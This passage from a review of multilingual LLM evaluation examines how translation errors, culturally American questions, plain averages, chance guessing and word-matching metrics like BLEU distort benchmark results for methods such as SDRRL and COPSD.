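*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* estimates the cost of translation errors in three tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in 63% of the cases studied. A model was about 6.8 points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had an error, after allowing for the language, the model, the test and whether the model had solved the English original. Multiplying the two figures gives an average loss of about 4.3 points:

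0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3.

These errors lowered the scores of all eight models by similar amounts, so removing their estimated effect left the ranking almost unchanged. However, the estimate is based on a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard for other reasons. GPT-5.2 also agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were.

The damage can be much worse in smaller languages. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, checked samples from 12 Icelandic tests. They found no valid questions among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Less than 10% of the MMLU sample was valid, though it had only 28 questions and the annotators often disagreed about them. By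 contrast, they found no severely flawed questions in the sample from another test, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

Belebele, the reading test that Zhang and colleagues used for SDRRL, was also worse than expected. Its creators say that fluent experts translated it without machine translation. But one Icelandic question about countries translates the correct answer, Turkey, as *kalkúnn* (the bird) instead of *Tyrkland* (the country). Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation for at least some of the work. Icelandic wasn't one of SDRRL's languages, so this doesn't show that SDRRL's scores are wrong, but it is a reason to check Belebele's versions in other languages.

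Translation errors can also make a test too easy. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that grammatical gender can give away the answer when a system translates the question and the options separately. Suppose an English question says that a carpenter cuts wood with a ___ and offers "saw", "hammer", "nail" and "brush". If the Spanish version has "una" before the blank, only the feminine noun "sierra" fits, so a model can choose it without knowing anything about carpentry.

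Similarly, a model trained on machine translations may learn to interpret their mistakes. If its training data used *kalkúnn* for the country Turkey, the model could answer the faulty Icelandic question correctly, but that wouldn't help a speaker who writes *Tyrkland*. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that models tuned to translated tests may favour unnatural language, especially where there is little native text to counteract this. SDRRL and COPSD both train on machine-translated questions, but their main tests are, at least officially, human translations, so their gains are less likely to come from learning machine-translation errors.

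### Questions that assume American knowledge

A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law, even when it is translated perfectly. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect, ranging from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. North America or Europe was the region concerned in 84.9% of the questions that depended on a region, and 73.9% of the questions tied to Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

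Scoring these questions separately changes which models look best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on the whole sample, then on each part. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culturally neutral questions, and 5.7 changed rank on the culturally dependent ones.

Culture may not explain all of that difference. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one. The culturally dependent set is smaller, at 792 questions, and has a much larger share of humanities questions. Comparing it with random samples of the same size and subject mix would better show how much culture matters.

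The INCLUDE benchmark avoids translation by using questions from local exams. These questions are more likely to cover what people in a country need to know, but they differ between languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its exams are harder. Like local safety prompts, they are better for comparing models within a language than for comparing scores across languages.

Local questions can also reveal gains that translated ones miss. In Takase and Honda's comparison, described earlier, further training on Japanese text helped Llama 3.1 much more on questions about Japan than on translated arithmetic. Self-distillation could do the opposite, raising scores on translated tests without adding local knowledge.

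### An average can rise while the weakest language falls

Most papers summarise their results as an average over languages, which can hide changes in individual languages. For example, in the comparison between COPSD and GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, GRPO raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average score on AfriMGSM from 9.11% to 9.18%. The table converts some of Liu and colleagues' percentages into the number of problems solved, out of 250 per language.

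| Problems solved by Qwen3-1.7B | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 28 | 39 |
| Kinyarwanda | 17 | 24 |
| Ewe | 25 | 18 |
| Vai | 12 | 6 |
| Igbo | 9 | 7 |
| **All 17 languages** | **387** | **390** |

Igbo, the weakest language before training, got worse. Vai fell even further and became the weakest. Eight languages improved, eight declined and one stayed the same. Without Lingala, the average would have fallen by 0.2 points instead of rising. Igbo's loss of two problems and the overall gain of three problems out of 4,250 could both easily be chance.

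A plain average also depends heavily on which languages researchers include. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 69.2% of the Swahili problems and averaged 19.4% across all 17 languages, but the average would be 16.3% without Swahili. A plain average also gives each language equal weight however many people speak it, so it doesn't describe what a typical user would experience. Reports should give the lowest score and the number of languages that got worse alongside the average.

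### What would guessing score?

On a test with four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

(score − 25) / (100 − 25).

On Belebele, SDRRL averaged 50.6% in its target languages and 66.3% in English, a ratio of about three quarters. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to 34% and 55%, and the ratio to about three fifths. Compared with English-only fine-tuning, SDRRL raised the corrected target-language score from 27% to 34%.

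Correcting for guessing matters most for weak languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports Belebele scores of 85 to 90% in English and below 32% in Yoruba. A score of 32% corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers.

A model can score near 25% on a four-choice test, about what guessing would produce, even in a language it can read. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports 23.1% on Belebele in Chinese but 42.5% in Korean. The web has far more Chinese than Korean text, so a fault in the prompt or the scoring seems a more likely cause than poor Chinese.

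Guessing can also affect AfriMGSM, although it has no answer options. COPSD's score counts a problem as solved if any of 12 answers is right. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of hitting the right number by luck, perhaps by combining two numbers from the question without understanding it. Over 12 independent attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

That is higher than the 9.11% that Qwen3-1.7B averaged before training. The real rate of lucky answers is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by checking how often the model's answers match the solution to a different problem. They should also report the share of single answers that are correct. For the smallest model after COPSD, that share could range from about 1.4%, if every problem were equally hard, to 15.5%, if the model always solved some problems and never the others.

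### Which language does the model reason in?

A model may solve a Swahili problem by reasoning in English, so its score depends on whether researchers allow this. Peter and colleagues note that in the original MGSM experiments, two early models did better when they reasoned in English. Liu and colleagues cite later research by Qi and others, which found that controlling the language of reasoning lowers accuracy.

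COPSD's tests make the model begin its reasoning in the target language, but a user who only wants the right answer may not care which language it reasons in. Liu and colleagues give no scores for models left free to reason in English. The untrained Qwen3-8B might solve more Zulu problems by reasoning in English than the trained one solves by reasoning in Zulu. To find out, researchers would need to test both models with and without the target-language start, and record which language each model used.

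### Counting words that match

Marking is harder when the answer is a translation or a summary, because a good answer can take many forms. BLEU, the usual score for translation, compares the output with a human reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference.

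The formula treats languages unequally because they pack different amounts of meaning into a word. Suppose a translation says "our" where the reference says "my":

| | Reference | Output | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I live in my old house | I live in our old house | 5 of 6 |
| Finnish | Asun vanhassa talossani | Asun vanhassa talossamme | 2 of 3 |

The same mistake makes twice as large a share of the words wrong in Finnish, because the ending of *talossani* means both "in" and "my".

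In SDRRL's results for translation from English, Slovenian and Finnish change places depending on the measure. Slovenian is nine points ahead on BLEU (30.09 against 20.88) but two points behind on COMET (82.63 against 84.62), which imitates human ratings. COMET can also be less reliable in languages for which it had few human ratings to learn from. Researchers built *SSA-COMET* (2025) for African languages, using translations in which people had marked the errors.

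Summaries have the same problem. SDRRL's Japanese and Korean models scored within about a point of each other on Belebele, but on summarisation the Japanese model scored 22.8 and the Korean model 7.4. Korean attaches particles to its nouns, so a correct noun with a different particle may not count as a match, and how the scoring program splits each language into words may widen the gap. The reference summaries can also be poor. *BURMESE-SAN* (2026) found inaccurate summaries and missing information in the Burmese part of XL-SUM, the collection that SDRRL used.

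Comparing the same language before and after training avoids much of this, but a gain of one BLEU point still needn't mean the same improvement in Finnish as in Portuguese. An average gain across 14 languages therefore doesn't clearly show how much quality improved.

### How far do these faults affect the evidence?

Nearly all the evidence that self-distillation improves or preserves general ability comes from translated tests. For SDRRL and COPSD, most of the tests' faults matter less than they would in a comparison between languages, because the original and trained models answered the same questions, and a mistranslated question usually lowers both scores.

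Marking faults don't cancel out as fully, because training can change how a model writes its answers. If it learns to put its answer in the expected box or use the expected digits, its score rises even if its arithmetic doesn't improve. This may explain part of COPSD's gains and part of the rise in Qwen3's MGSM score after MSD.

The choice of languages limits SDRRL's evidence more than COPSD's. Ten of the 14 languages in SDRRL's main experiment are European, and the others are Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. COPSD covers 17 African languages, but only in mathematics. MSD's tests of general ability include some low-resource languages, such as Yoruba, but they mainly check that safety training did no harm, so they provide little evidence of whether the model became more useful to speakers of those languages.

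None of the three methods' main results depends on fluent speakers reading the answers. Programs scored the capability tests, and judge models graded MSD's safety answers. This leaves a large gap in the evaluation of COPSD, which is meant to improve reasoning in the target language but gets credit for a correct final number even if the reasoning is unreadable.

Liu and colleagues did examine the reasoning for repetition, using a program that calculates

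repeat rate = 1 − (distinct word sequences / all word sequences).

COPSD lowered this repetition rate, which is good evidence that the smallest model got stuck in loops less often. But nonsense that never repeats itself would also get a perfect score. To check whether the solutions are coherent, fluent speakers could read a few dozen in each language, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark whether each step makes sense.
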